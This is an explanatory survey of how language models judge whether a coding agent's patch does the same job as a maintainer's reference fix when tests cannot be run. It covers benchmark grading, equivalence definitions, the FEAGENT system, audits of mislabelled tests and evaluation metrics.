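# Language models as judges of whether a code patch matches a reference fix when no tests can be run

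## What is being judged when a patch has no tests?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing the files of a software project. People mostly use it to fix reported faults or add features. The usual way to find out whether its edit works is to run tests, which are small programs that call the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. When nobody can run tests, a second language model can act as judge. It reads the fault report, the edit that the project's maintainers accepted, and the agent's edit, then judges whether the agent's edit does the same job as the accepted one. Researchers use these judgments to score and train agents.

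Suppose a small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts a text such as `"1h30m"` into a number of seconds. A user reports that the function crashes on `"1h 30m"`, with a space. This report is an *issue*. The library's files and their change history form a *repository*. A maintainer fixes the fault by adding one line at the top of the function that deletes every space from the text. A set of edits like this is a *patch*, and developers usually submit one as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge it into the project. Since the maintainers merged this patch, it is the *reference patch* (many papers call it the "gold" or "golden" patch).

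An agent working from the same issue leaves the top of the function unchanged and instead rewrites the pattern that matches a number followed by a unit, so that the pattern allows spaces. This is the *candidate patch*, and it shares no lines with the maintainer's. Both versions return 5,400 seconds for `"1h 30m"`. For the unusual input `"1 0m"`, the maintainer's version removes the space and returns 600 seconds, while the agent's version raises an error. Whether that difference should count depends on what "the same behaviour" means, which the next section discusses.

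### How tests grade a patch

A careful maintainer adds a test with the fix to check that `"1h 30m"` gives 5,400. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is a *fail-to-pass test*. An older test checks that `"90m"` gives 5,400. It passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, so it is a *pass-to-pass test*, which guards against fixes that break something else.

*SWE-bench*, a benchmark for coding agents, bases its grading on this habit. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched test files. They then ran the tests before and after each reference patch. They dropped about half of the candidates because something would not install or run, and further checks, including one requiring at least one fail-to-pass test,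 left 2,294 tasks.

A script grades the agent on each of these tasks. It resets the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the maintainers' test files (which the agent has not seen), applies the candidate patch and runs the tests. The agent has resolved the task only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. The script does not use the text of the reference patch, so the agent's version of `parse_duration` would get full marks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys successors based on the same design, such as SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual variants.

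The verdict from running the tests is the *execution label*, and most studies measure a judge by how often it agrees with that label. The label is a good standard but an imperfect one, so a judge that disagrees with it is not always wrong. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) notes that tests establish agreement "only on the executed inputs", so a patch can pass and still differ from the reference fix on an untested input such as `"1 0m"`. A correct patch can also fail when a test requires a particular function name that the issue never mentioned. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes a way to check for wrongful failures. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and if such a copy is recorded as failing, the test set-up is probably at fault.

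### Missing, unrunnable and expensive tests

Papers that propose judging patches without execution tend to give one reason, that tests are unavailable. This can mean that no test exists for the change, that tests exist but nobody can get them to run, or that the tests would run but take substantial resources. Which of these is true determines what a judge can look at and whether anyone can check its verdicts.

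**Often no tests exist.** In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found corresponding tests for only 28.11% of resolved issues in projects with over 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They looked only at Python projects and excluded pull requests that had very short or very long descriptions or touched more than five files. Of the pull requests that remained, 102,494 changed a test file. One passage in the paper gives 28.11% as the share *without* tests, but the appendix that describes the count gives it as the share with them. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) gathered 29.5 million pull requests across many languages and found almost the same share, with 8.6 million (29%) having tests.

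Existing tests may still cover a pull request that adds none of its own, but in Python they often don't. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the existing test suites on 1,664 merged Python pull requests written by agents. In 64.8% of them, no existing test executed a single changed line. Existing tests covered 27.0% of changed lines in Python, compared with 61.5% in Java. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that touch a test file rose from 31% to 52% over 2025. But Dipongkor and colleagues found that, among Python pull requests with test changes, only 22.5% had changes that raised the coverage of the agent's own code.

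Having a model write the missing tests requires somewhere to run them, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) suggests that writing them is still hard for models. The best model's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch for 59.29% of tasks. The model scored 9.21% when its tests also had to distinguish other correct patches from incorrect ones.

**Tests exist but nobody can run them.** A test suite needs an *environment* with the right version of the language, every library the project depends on, and a working command that starts the tests. Engineers usually store this in a Docker image, a packaged copy of a small operating system with everything installed. Badertdinov and colleagues had an agent build environments, and it succeeded on only around 20% of repositories in a single attempt. In a separate trial on 103 repositories, the best configuration's success rate rose from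 27.1% with one attempt to 62.7% with ten. They list incompatible tool versions, missing system libraries, and packages behind private registries or passwords among the causes of failure. They also excluded systems that need several services or an outside database. A suite can load properly and then fail because such a service is missing, so *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) reports separate success rates for loading and running.

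Security fixes that developers carry back to older versions of a program often come without a developer test that can be run. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) covers 634 such fixes, and the reference patch touched a test-related file in 179 of them. Only 45 of those 179 also had a version that builds, a developer test that runs, and a working exploit that the reference patch blocks.

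Private, enterprise and legacy code also belongs here or among the projects with no tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives such code as the main reason for wanting a judge, and this seems the reason most likely to last. It is hard to estimate how much of this code exists because all the counts above come from public repositories.

**Running the tests is possible but expensive.** In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 and about two weeks on 64 machines to build 45,320 Python environments, or about $20 each. Environments also need storage, and the 32,079 that Badertdinov and colleagues kept take up 26 terabytes. But expense has quickly become a weaker argument for using a judge. In 2025, Xu and colleagues cited seven minutes of human work per Docker image. A year later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, had 807,693 environments,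 built by an agent that succeeded on 75.9% of the pull requests it tried. They had first discarded every pull request without tests, so cheaper building does not help with those.

A judge that explores the repository saves the work of building a test environment, but a judge isn't necessarily faster than tests once that environment exists. When Zeng and colleagues timed training runs, an agent's attempt at an issue took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring the result added between 41 and 180 seconds, whether tests or a model did the scoring.

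Researchers need tests that run to measure a judge against execution labels, so nearly everything known about these judges comes from projects where running the tests would have made a judge unnecessary. Some judges also read test code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) let their judge read the fail-to-pass tests but not run them. That setup is a fair approximation of a project whose tests exist but can't be run, though it gives the judge more information than it would have in a project with no tests.

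### What the judge receives and returns

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model judge as a function. The function takes a type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two, or ranking several), a criterion, the item or items, and optionally a reference. It returns a result, with an explanation and feedback if wanted. The judge considered here scores one patch at a time for correctness and is given the reference fix, which makes it a *reference-conditioned judge*.

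The simplest prompt for a model judge fits on half a page. Zeng and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert code reviewer, show it the issue, the reference patch and the candidate patch, and ask for a 1 if the candidate solves the issue and a 0 if not. If one can read the raw values the model assigns to the two possible answers (*logits*), one can compute a finer score. With ℓ₁ for "1" and ℓ₀ for "0", the score is exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁)), a number between 0 and 1. Other judges are given more context, up to the whole repository, and some are asked a different question. Ugare and Chandra ask whether the two patches would produce the same test outcomes, which differs slightly from asking whether the candidate solves the issue.

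Correct patches can look very different from each other, so the judge has to use the reference as an example of correct behaviour, not as text to match. In one of Zeng and colleagues' cases, from the plotting library matplotlib, the maintainers introduced a helper variable and the agent wrote the condition inline. The agent's patch passed the tests but scored 0.468 out of 1 in a plain text comparison with the reference.

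Three relatives of this judge appear throughout the literature:

- A *reference-free judge* sees the issue and the candidate without any accepted fix. Xu and colleagues' model, R4P, is one: it reads four candidate patches for the same issue side by side and names the correct ones.
- A *trained reward model* has learned to score from labelled examples. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained theirs on agents' full working records, every command and edit included, with labels from fail-to-pass tests. It sees no reference patch and answers YES or NO, which a formula like the one above turns into a score.
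- A *rubric grader* works from a list of criteria that a model has drawn up for the issue, and checks the patch against each.

Types of judge can overlap. The main judge in *Dockerless*, for example, was trained on labelled patches and also sees the reference fix. The information a judge was shown is therefore more useful for interpreting its results than the name its makers give it.

### Counting the mistakes

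Suppose a judge rules on 200 candidate patches whose execution labels are known. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass (correct) | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Tests fail (wrong) | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

A *false acceptance* is a wrong patch that the judge accepts. Here the judge accepts 24 of 120 wrong patches, so the false-positive rate is 20%. A *false rejection* is a correct patch that the judge rejects. It rejects 8 of 80 correct patches, so the false-negative rate is 10%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the label, which is 168 of 200, or 84%.

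Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of patches. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, evaluates 200 patches from a weaker agent that gets only 20 right, it accepts 18 correct patches and 36 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 81%, but two thirds of the patches it accepts are wrong, up from a quarter. A judge that rejected every patch would have 90% accuracy.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the chance agreement, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). In the table, 40% of patches pass the tests and the judge accepts 48%, so chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.504, and kappa is 0.68. Kappa drops to 0.40 for the weaker agent and is zero for the judge that rejects everything. It also suits comparisons between a judge and a human reviewer, where neither is clearly the standard.

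*AUC* applies to judges that return a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though some papers multiply by 100. If three correct patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct patch scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.83. AUC needs no cut-off between accepting and rejecting, and it does not depend on the proportion of correct patches. It also does not measure *calibration*, which is whether a score matches the actual chance that a patch is correct. A judge can rank patches well even if only 60% of those it scores at 0.9 are correct, and Shum and colleagues treat calibration as a separate requirement.

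Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse depends on how the judge is used, and it has two main uses in training. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues a model's training on examples for it to imitate, and in SFT filtering the judge chooses those examples. Zeng and colleagues scored 16,000 recorded attempts and kept the top 4,000. A false rejection there wastes an attempt, while a false acceptance gives the model a wrong patch to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model being trained, called the *policy*, makes several attempts at each issue, and training uses the judge's scores as rewards to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A false acceptance then rewards the policy for a patch that does not work.

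## What counts as the same behaviour?

The two fixes to `parse_duration` agree on `"1h 30m"` and disagree on `"1 0m"`. Under the strictest definition of "the same behaviour", that one disagreement is enough to make them different. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, calling two programs equivalent when they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs. Proving equivalence is much harder than refuting it, because the input text can be any length and there is always another untested input that might produce a mismatch.

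No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem shows that no procedure always stops with the right answer to a question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

A perfect equivalence checker cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem. For any program Q with a fixed input, we can make a copy of `parse_duration` that first runs Q, throws away the result, and then does its usual work. The copy returns exactly what the original returns if Q eventually stops, but never returns if Q runs forever. Checking whether the copy is equivalent to the original would therefore determine whether Q stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

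Equivalence can still be settled for many particular pairs of programs. For example, some of EquiBench's short assembly programs come with a formal proof of equivalence from the tool that generated them. Code in a large repository is poorly suited to such proofs. Ugare and Chandra note that it often has no formal specification, and that developers rely on assumptions they never write down, such as that a year stored as an integer is positive. Anyone comparing two patches therefore has to ask a narrower question than whether they are fully equivalent.

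### Equivalence modulo tests

Ugare and Chandra use a narrower definition, under which two patches are *equivalent modulo tests* if and only if each of the repository's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests has the same outcome for both. A judge that cannot run the tests has to predict these outcomes, and theirs does so by tracing each test through the code.

The definition only requires two patches to have the same test outcomes, so patches that fail the same tests are equivalent. When one of the two is the reference patch, which passes every test, the candidate is equivalent only if it also passes every test. Equivalence to the reference then matches the execution label. The `parse_duration` fixes are equivalent modulo the two tests described earlier. Adding a test for `"1 0m"` would make the same two patches inequivalent.

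The choice of tests matters in practice. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. They ran all the test files in each repository on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a functional test that the reference patch passed. One, for the web framework Django, rewrote a function that encodes session data and failed an existing test of the matching decoding function, in a file that SWE-bench does not run.

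### Equivalence within a stated scope

A more general approach is to write down which inputs and which kinds of behaviour matter. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* does this with a specification of four parts, Σ = (D, O, Γ, τ):

- D is the *input domain*, the set of inputs that count, together with any starting state that matters.
- O lists the *observables*. These can include the return value, exceptions, effects on files or databases, changes to objects the caller can reach, and whether the program finishes. Each has its own comparison rule, such as a tolerance for decimal numbers.
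- Γ holds the *environment assumptions*, meaning what the comparison takes for granted about libraries, services, files and clocks.
- τ is the *resource policy*, which sets time limits and says how to treat a program that exceeds them.

⟦P⟧(x) denotes everything program P does on input x, given Γ and τ. Programs P and Q are equivalent under Σ if O(⟦P⟧(x)) = O(⟦Q⟧(x)) for every x in D. A difference on an input outside D is not a counterexample, and internal details matter only if O exposes them. The specification has to be fixed before the comparison starts. Otherwise someone could remove an input from D after finding that the programs differ on it.

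For `parse_duration`, suppose the documentation describes a duration as a series of numbers, each followed by its unit, with optional spaces between pairs. Let D be all texts of that form, O the return value and the type of any exception, Γ an unmodified Python standard library, and τ a limit of one second. Both patches return the same number of seconds for every text in D, so they are equivalent under this scope. If D instead contains all texts and the rest stays the same, the patches are no longer equivalent, because D now includes `"1 0m"`, on which they differ.

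Changing the observables can have the same effect. Suppose D also includes texts with an unknown unit, such as `"1x 30m"`. Both versions raise the same type of error, so they remain equivalent. But if the error message quotes the offending text, the maintainer's version quotes it with the space already deleted, so the patches differ once O includes the message.

A real case of this kind is django-11066, a Django issue about renaming a stored record. The reference and an agent's patch both return `None`, so comparing return values shows no difference. But the agent's patch clears a cache only for the default database, a limit the reference doesn't have, so the two differ if O includes side effects.

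EquiBench also varies its definition of equivalence by type of program. It contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, half of them labelled equivalent, and each prompt states the definition that applies. For programs that run on graphics processors, rounding errors don't count. For assembly code, only the specified output registers have to match. One set of C programs has a far stricter definition, which requires the internal state to match at every corresponding point. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order could be equivalent under the graphics processor definition but not under the one for these C programs.

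A GitHub issue doesn't include such a specification. If a model is asked only whether a candidate does the same job as the reference, it has to choose D and O itself, and two judges can disagree about a patch only because they chose differently.

### How FEAGENT compares two programs

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* applies scoped equivalence in FEAGENT, a system meant for code that nobody can run. FEAGENT takes two programs and a specification, and uses language models to predict what the programs would do. When it compares patches, the two programs are the repository with the reference applied and the repository with the candidate applied.

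1. **Build a graph of each program.** Parsing software records the files, functions, statements and variables as nodes. Links between them show which function calls which, where each branch leads and where values flow. If the software cannot find the target of a call, it keeps the call in the graph as an unresolved node.
2. **List the obligations.** FEAGENT matches up the corresponding functions, inputs and branches, and derives questions that the comparison must settle. For `parse_duration`, one such *obligation* would be whether both versions accept a space between two digits.
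3. **Collect evidence from the graph.** A model investigates each obligation by querying small parts of the graph. It must cite graph nodes and source lines for every claim, and FEAGENT discards claims without them.
4. **Propose inputs.** For obligations that remain open, a model suggests inputs likely to separate the programs, such as empty values or values on either side of a threshold. `"1 0m"` is the sort of input this step should find. The model does not predict any outputs here.
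5. **Predict each program's behaviour separately.** Two *surrogates*, which are also language models, each receive one program and the same input. Neither sees the other program or the other prediction. Each traces the code step by step and predicts the return value, exceptions, side effects, changed objects and termination. A further check looks for inconsistencies in each trace, such as a branch that the values could not have reached.
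6. **Apply fixed rules.** Ordinary code compares the predictions field by field and then decides, in a set order that no model can override.

FEAGENT applies its rules in order. If a needed graph or comparison rule is missing, the verdict is UNCLEAR. Next, a stable mismatch on an input inside D gives INEQUIVALENT, unless it depends on an unresolved fact about the environment. If the evidence conflicts or repeated predictions disagree, the verdict is UNCLEAR. FEAGENT returns EQUIVALENT only when it has settled every mandatory obligation, found no contradiction and reached a preset confidence threshold. All remaining cases are UNCLEAR. By contrast, the simple prompt of Zeng and colleagues requires a 1 or a 0, so the model must give a verdict even when it has no basis for choosing.

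The paper separates the surrogates because a model that sees both programs may assume they agree and describe each one to fit that assumption. That is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that removes the blinding or the graph, so it is unclear how much either contributes. Blinding also can't help when both surrogates make the same mistake about how a library behaves, because their predictions then match despite being wrong. EQUIVALENT therefore means that a limited search found no difference, which is much weaker than a proof.

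### What running the code confirmed

The researchers tested FEAGENT on code that could be run, using Claude Opus 4.6 in every model role. Whenever FEAGENT disagreed with the existing label, they ran both programs on an input taken from FEAGENT's reasoning.

The first audit covered 1,200 of EquiBench's pairs, all Python programs from programming contests. FEAGENT disagreed with the published label on 230 pairs, and running the programs confirmed that the label was wrong for 216 of them (93.9%). These errors arose because Li and colleagues labelled two submissions as equivalent if the contest site had accepted both. A site accepts any submission that passes its tests, so the labels recorded equivalence modulo tests, but the models were asked about equivalence on all valid inputs.

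In one mislabelled pair, both programs add up the decimal digits of a fraction. One uses exact long division and the other uses the computer's rounded decimal arithmetic. For the first 16 decimals of 10/3, the exact version gives 48 and the rounded version gives 50, because rounding turns the last 3 into a 5.

All 216 errors came from two categories in which the paired programs use different algorithms. The audit could confirm errors only in pairs labelled equivalent, because a counterexample disproves equivalence but failing to find one does not prove it. The two categories contain 400 such pairs, so more than half of those labels were wrong. That share is surprisingly high, and it depends on every counterexample being a valid input under the contest's rules, which the audit procedure requires. The errors also make older scores on EquiBench hard to interpret. In early 2025, the best of the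 17 models tested by Li and colleagues reached 78.0% accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that models tended to call heavily restructured programs inequivalent, but some of those answers were probably right in the contest categories.

The second audit is closer to the task of judging patches. A coding agent running GPT-OSS-120B produced 331 patches that passed all the tests on SWE-bench Verified. FEAGENT flagged 109 of them as behaving differently from the reference patch, and execution confirmed 94. Another 14 were false alarms, for instance because other code compensated for the change or because the program could never reach the changed code, and one was inconclusive. So at least 94 of the 331 passing patches (28.4%) behave differently from the reference on some input.

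Nobody executed the other 222 patches to look for differences, so the audit shows how often FEAGENT is right when it reports a difference, but not how many differences it misses. This gap matters for anyone who wants to use such a system to accept patches, because missed differences lead to false acceptances.

Wang and colleagues found a similar share by running code throughout. Their tool, PatchDiff, has a model write tests that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. It then runs each test 20 times under both patches to filter out unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference from the reference in 29.6% of the 877 passing patches. This is probably also an underestimate, because GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the tests.

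### Different from the reference, or wrong?

The 28.4% and 29.6% figures are not error rates for patches. Wang and colleagues manually checked a sample of 77 patches for which PatchDiff had found a difference, using the issue, the repository and the tests. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, about two thirds, because the issue did not say what should happen.

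*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that an evaluation should distinguish between finding that a patch behaves differently from the reference fix and finding that it is incorrect. Differences can arise in several ways, some of which are much better evidence of a fault than others.

A candidate may *lose* behaviour that the reference keeps. In the mathematics library SymPy, creating a point with automatic evaluation off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the coordinates were real (sympy-22714). The reference corrected the check that raised the error. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The tests passed because none of them included such a point. Half of the 22 wrong patches similarly fixed the reported issue but broke something else.

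A candidate may also add behaviour. Extra changes explained the difference in 21 of the 77 cases, while missing changes explained it in 4. Some additions are harmless or useful, such as handling an unusual input that the reference does not handle. Others are mistakes. For example, one Django patch fixed the reported fault but also repeated a line, which put duplicate entries in a list. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* calls added behaviour an "extension candidate" and leaves open whether it is an improvement, since comparing two programs cannot show what the user wanted.

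Most often, the two patches make the same change in slightly different ways, and the issue doesn't cover the point where they differ. In one matplotlib issue, saving a figure to a file with Python's standard tool for storing objects caused a crash (matplotlib-25311). With the agent's fix, a reloaded figure has an empty `canvas` attribute, whereas the maintainers' fix keeps the attribute working. The reporter asked only for the crash to stop, and emptying such an attribute is common practice. A maintainer might well object to the agent's fix, but nothing in the issue rules it out.

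The reference is also an imperfect specification, because it can include changes unrelated to the issue. Such a change caused the difference between patch and reference in two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct.

The undecided cases leave a wide range of possible error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are certainly wrong, including those that failed when they ran every test file. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Better judges would not narrow this range much, because nobody has decided what the desired behaviour is. A judge that has to answer yes or no will still give a verdict on each undecided patch. It should reject these patches if it is asked whether the candidate matches the reference, but it should accept many of them if it is asked whether the candidate resolves the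 issue.

### Tests also mislabel patches

Execution labels have this problem too. Where the issue doesn't specify a behaviour, a test suite must still accept or reject each patch, and it usually follows the reference fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Several audits in 2026 found that many tasks don't meet this standard, either because their tests reject solutions that satisfy the instructions or because they accept solutions that don't.

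**Tests can reject correct patches.** One issue in the code checker Pylint (pylint-4551) was a request to show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so the tests crash on import if a correct fix has no function with that name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example from an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. The tasks were chosen because a model often failed them, so the share would be lower for the benchmark as a whole.

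OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After agents with access to each repository investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249. Some tests demanded unstated details, and others were so thin that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though about half of those 480 had problems in the grading scripts or environment. In 141 tasks, the main fault was a test requirement that the instructions never stated.

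The most detailed evidence comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each issue, the reference patch and the relevant code, and examined every check in the fail-to-pass tests. When either model suspected that a check could reject a correct fix, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference on that detail. The suspicion counted only if the tests rejected this alternative and the model behind it judged the alternative a reasonable reading of the issue.

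By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. About half of these findings involved behaviour that was not requested in the issue. In moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, one issue was a request to split long results from one function into pages, but a test required the same for a second function (moto-5137). Other tests required exact wording. In the data library pandas, one issue was a request for a warning about an outdated feature, and the test accepted only the maintainers' own sentence (pandas-53409).

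A model still judges whether an alternative fix is reasonable. Two of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the audit's verdicts, and both agreed that the issue and repository left the matter open for only 33 of 45 flagged checks, so the 55% may be somewhat high. But adding the missing requirement to issues clearly helped. Across 154 repaired tasks, a small model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its 8 attempts, while its results did not change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again. For one moto task, adding a single sentence with the expected error message raised the model's successes from zero to seven.

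**Tests accept wrong patches.** Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests on their audited tasks. The two models judged each patch from the issue and the surrounding code, without the reference patch or the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed this by giving the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the candidate. This rule avoids most arguments about behaviour the issue doesn't specify, because it considers only behaviour that the maintainers did not change and the candidate did. However, it misses every patch whose only fault is an incomplete fix.

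Even so, 26.1% of the passing patches were counted as wrong and another 37.3% remained undetermined. The two models agreed only moderately about which patches were incorrect (kappa 0.50). When the same two researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

These patches came from a small model, with 9 billion parameters, but stronger agents have the same problem. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers can reject a patch that works, so this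 figure is weaker evidence about behaviour.

A judge's measured accuracy can therefore be misleading when execution labels are the standard. A judge that made no mistakes about correctness would reject at least 26% of Zhang and colleagues' 1,854 passing patches, and the study would record each of those verdicts as a false rejection. A judge can also get credit for a wrong verdict. The reference patch for the pandas issue contains the exact warning sentence that the hidden test requires. A judge that sees the reference and rejects a patch for lacking that sentence will agree with the execution label, even though the patch does what the issue asked.

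## What can a judge tell from the patches alone?

The simplest way to compare a candidate patch with the reference patch is to measure how much text they share, which doesn't require a language model. The `difflib` module in Python's standard library computes a similarity ratio of 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

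Suppose the reference patch contains the line `if x < n:` and the candidate has `if x <= n:` instead. The lines have 9 and 10 characters, and all 9 characters of the first appear in order in the second, so their similarity ratio is 18/19, or about 0.95. But the two lines behave differently when x equals n.

A correct candidate might instead have `if n > x:`, which means the same as the reference line when x and n are numbers. `difflib` finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then searches again on either side of it, so it counts only matches that come in the same order. Here it matches `if` with the space after it, then `x`, then the colon, for 5 characters in all. It doubles that number and divides by the combined length of the two lines, which gives 10/18, or about 0.56. Because the faulty line scores much higher than this, any cut-off low enough to accept the correct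 line also accepts the faulty one.

More elaborate similarity measures have the same fault. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared runs of words and symbols, and CodeBLEU also compares the code's syntactic structure. Changing `<` to `<=` replaces one symbol and leaves the structure almost intact, whereas swapping the two sides of a comparison rearranges the whole expression. Other measures use a trained model to turn each text into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) and compare the lists. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline of this kind that compared agents' patches with the reference. Even with a tuned cut-off, the baseline accepted every patch, although more than two thirds of them failed the tests.

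*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared such measures with developers' ratings of 189 patches from program repair tools. It reports agreement as Kendall's rank correlation multiplied by 100, so 100 means a measure ranked the patches exactly as the developers did and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. BLEU scored 24.6, CodeBLEU 20.7 and the embedding measure BERTScore 0.7. METEOR, another measure from machine translation, scored highest at 39.6.

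Developers often mix a fix with unrelated changes, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PATCHEVAL*, a benchmark of security fixes. A candidate patch that contains only the fix then looks less similar to the reference than it should. The researchers separated the fixes from the unrelated changes by hand, but still rely mainly on running the code, because a patch can closely resemble the developer's yet leave the vulnerability open.

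Text similarity carries some information about whether a patch is correct. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a small model, Qwen3-32B, write 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. They then chose the patch whose text was most similar, by the `difflib` ratio, to the other 15. The chosen patch passed the tests on 33.2% of tasks, compared with 22.6% for a random choice. This method doesn't use the reference patch, so it probably works because correct patches resemble each other more than wrong ones do. SWE-RL, a method for training coding agents, uses the `difflib` ratio to the reference patch as its reward.

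### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model can do better than this because it can work out what `<` and `<=` do. The simplest method is to call the model once with only the issue and the two patches, as Zeng and colleagues do with a half-page prompt. The patches are usually *diffs*, which list the removed and added lines with three unchanged lines of context on either side.

Zeng and colleagues' prompt describes the reference as a correct solution but gives no instructions for judging a candidate that differs from it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses a more careful prompt, under which a candidate can be correct without matching the reference if it fixes the behaviour described in the issue, but a partial fix is incorrect. This judge also reads the maintainers' test changes. If a candidate would fail them only because of a detail the issue leaves open, such as the exact wording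 of an error message, the prompt instructs the judge to answer "correct" and report that the tests are too specific. That instruction covers cases like the pandas warning.

The form of the verdict also matters. With a plain yes or no, anyone can count the judge's errors, but nobody can rank the patches it accepts. Zeng and colleagues had four models answer 0 or 1 on 776 patches, half of them correct. The models' AUC, multiplied by 100, was:

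| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 patches) | Multi-SWE-bench Flash (276 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 |

If a judge gives only two scores and ties count as half, AUC is the average of the share of correct patches it accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects. When half the patches in a set are correct, this equals accuracy. GPT-5.4 therefore judged roughly three quarters of the patches correctly on Verified, which is all Python, but only about 60% on the multilingual set, where guessing would give 50%. The multilingual set is too small for the order of the four models on it to mean much. Every model scored more than 6 points lower on the multilingual set than on Verified, and GPT-5.4 scored 16 points lower.

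A scale gives the judge room for partial credit. Raghavendra and colleagues used one from 1 to 5:

- 5: the candidate is functionally equivalent to the reference, handles edge cases and follows good practice.
- 4: it fixes the main problem correctly, with small differences in approach or style.
- 3: it fixes part of the problem and may miss edge cases.
- 2: it attempts a fix but has serious faults, such as missing the underlying cause.
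- 1: it does not address the problem.

This scale combines behaviour and approach in one score. The agent's fix to `parse_duration` takes a different approach from the maintainer's but gives the same result on every documented input. It could reasonably get a 5 for its behaviour or a 4 for its approach, so we can't tell from a 4 whether the judge found a difference in behaviour.

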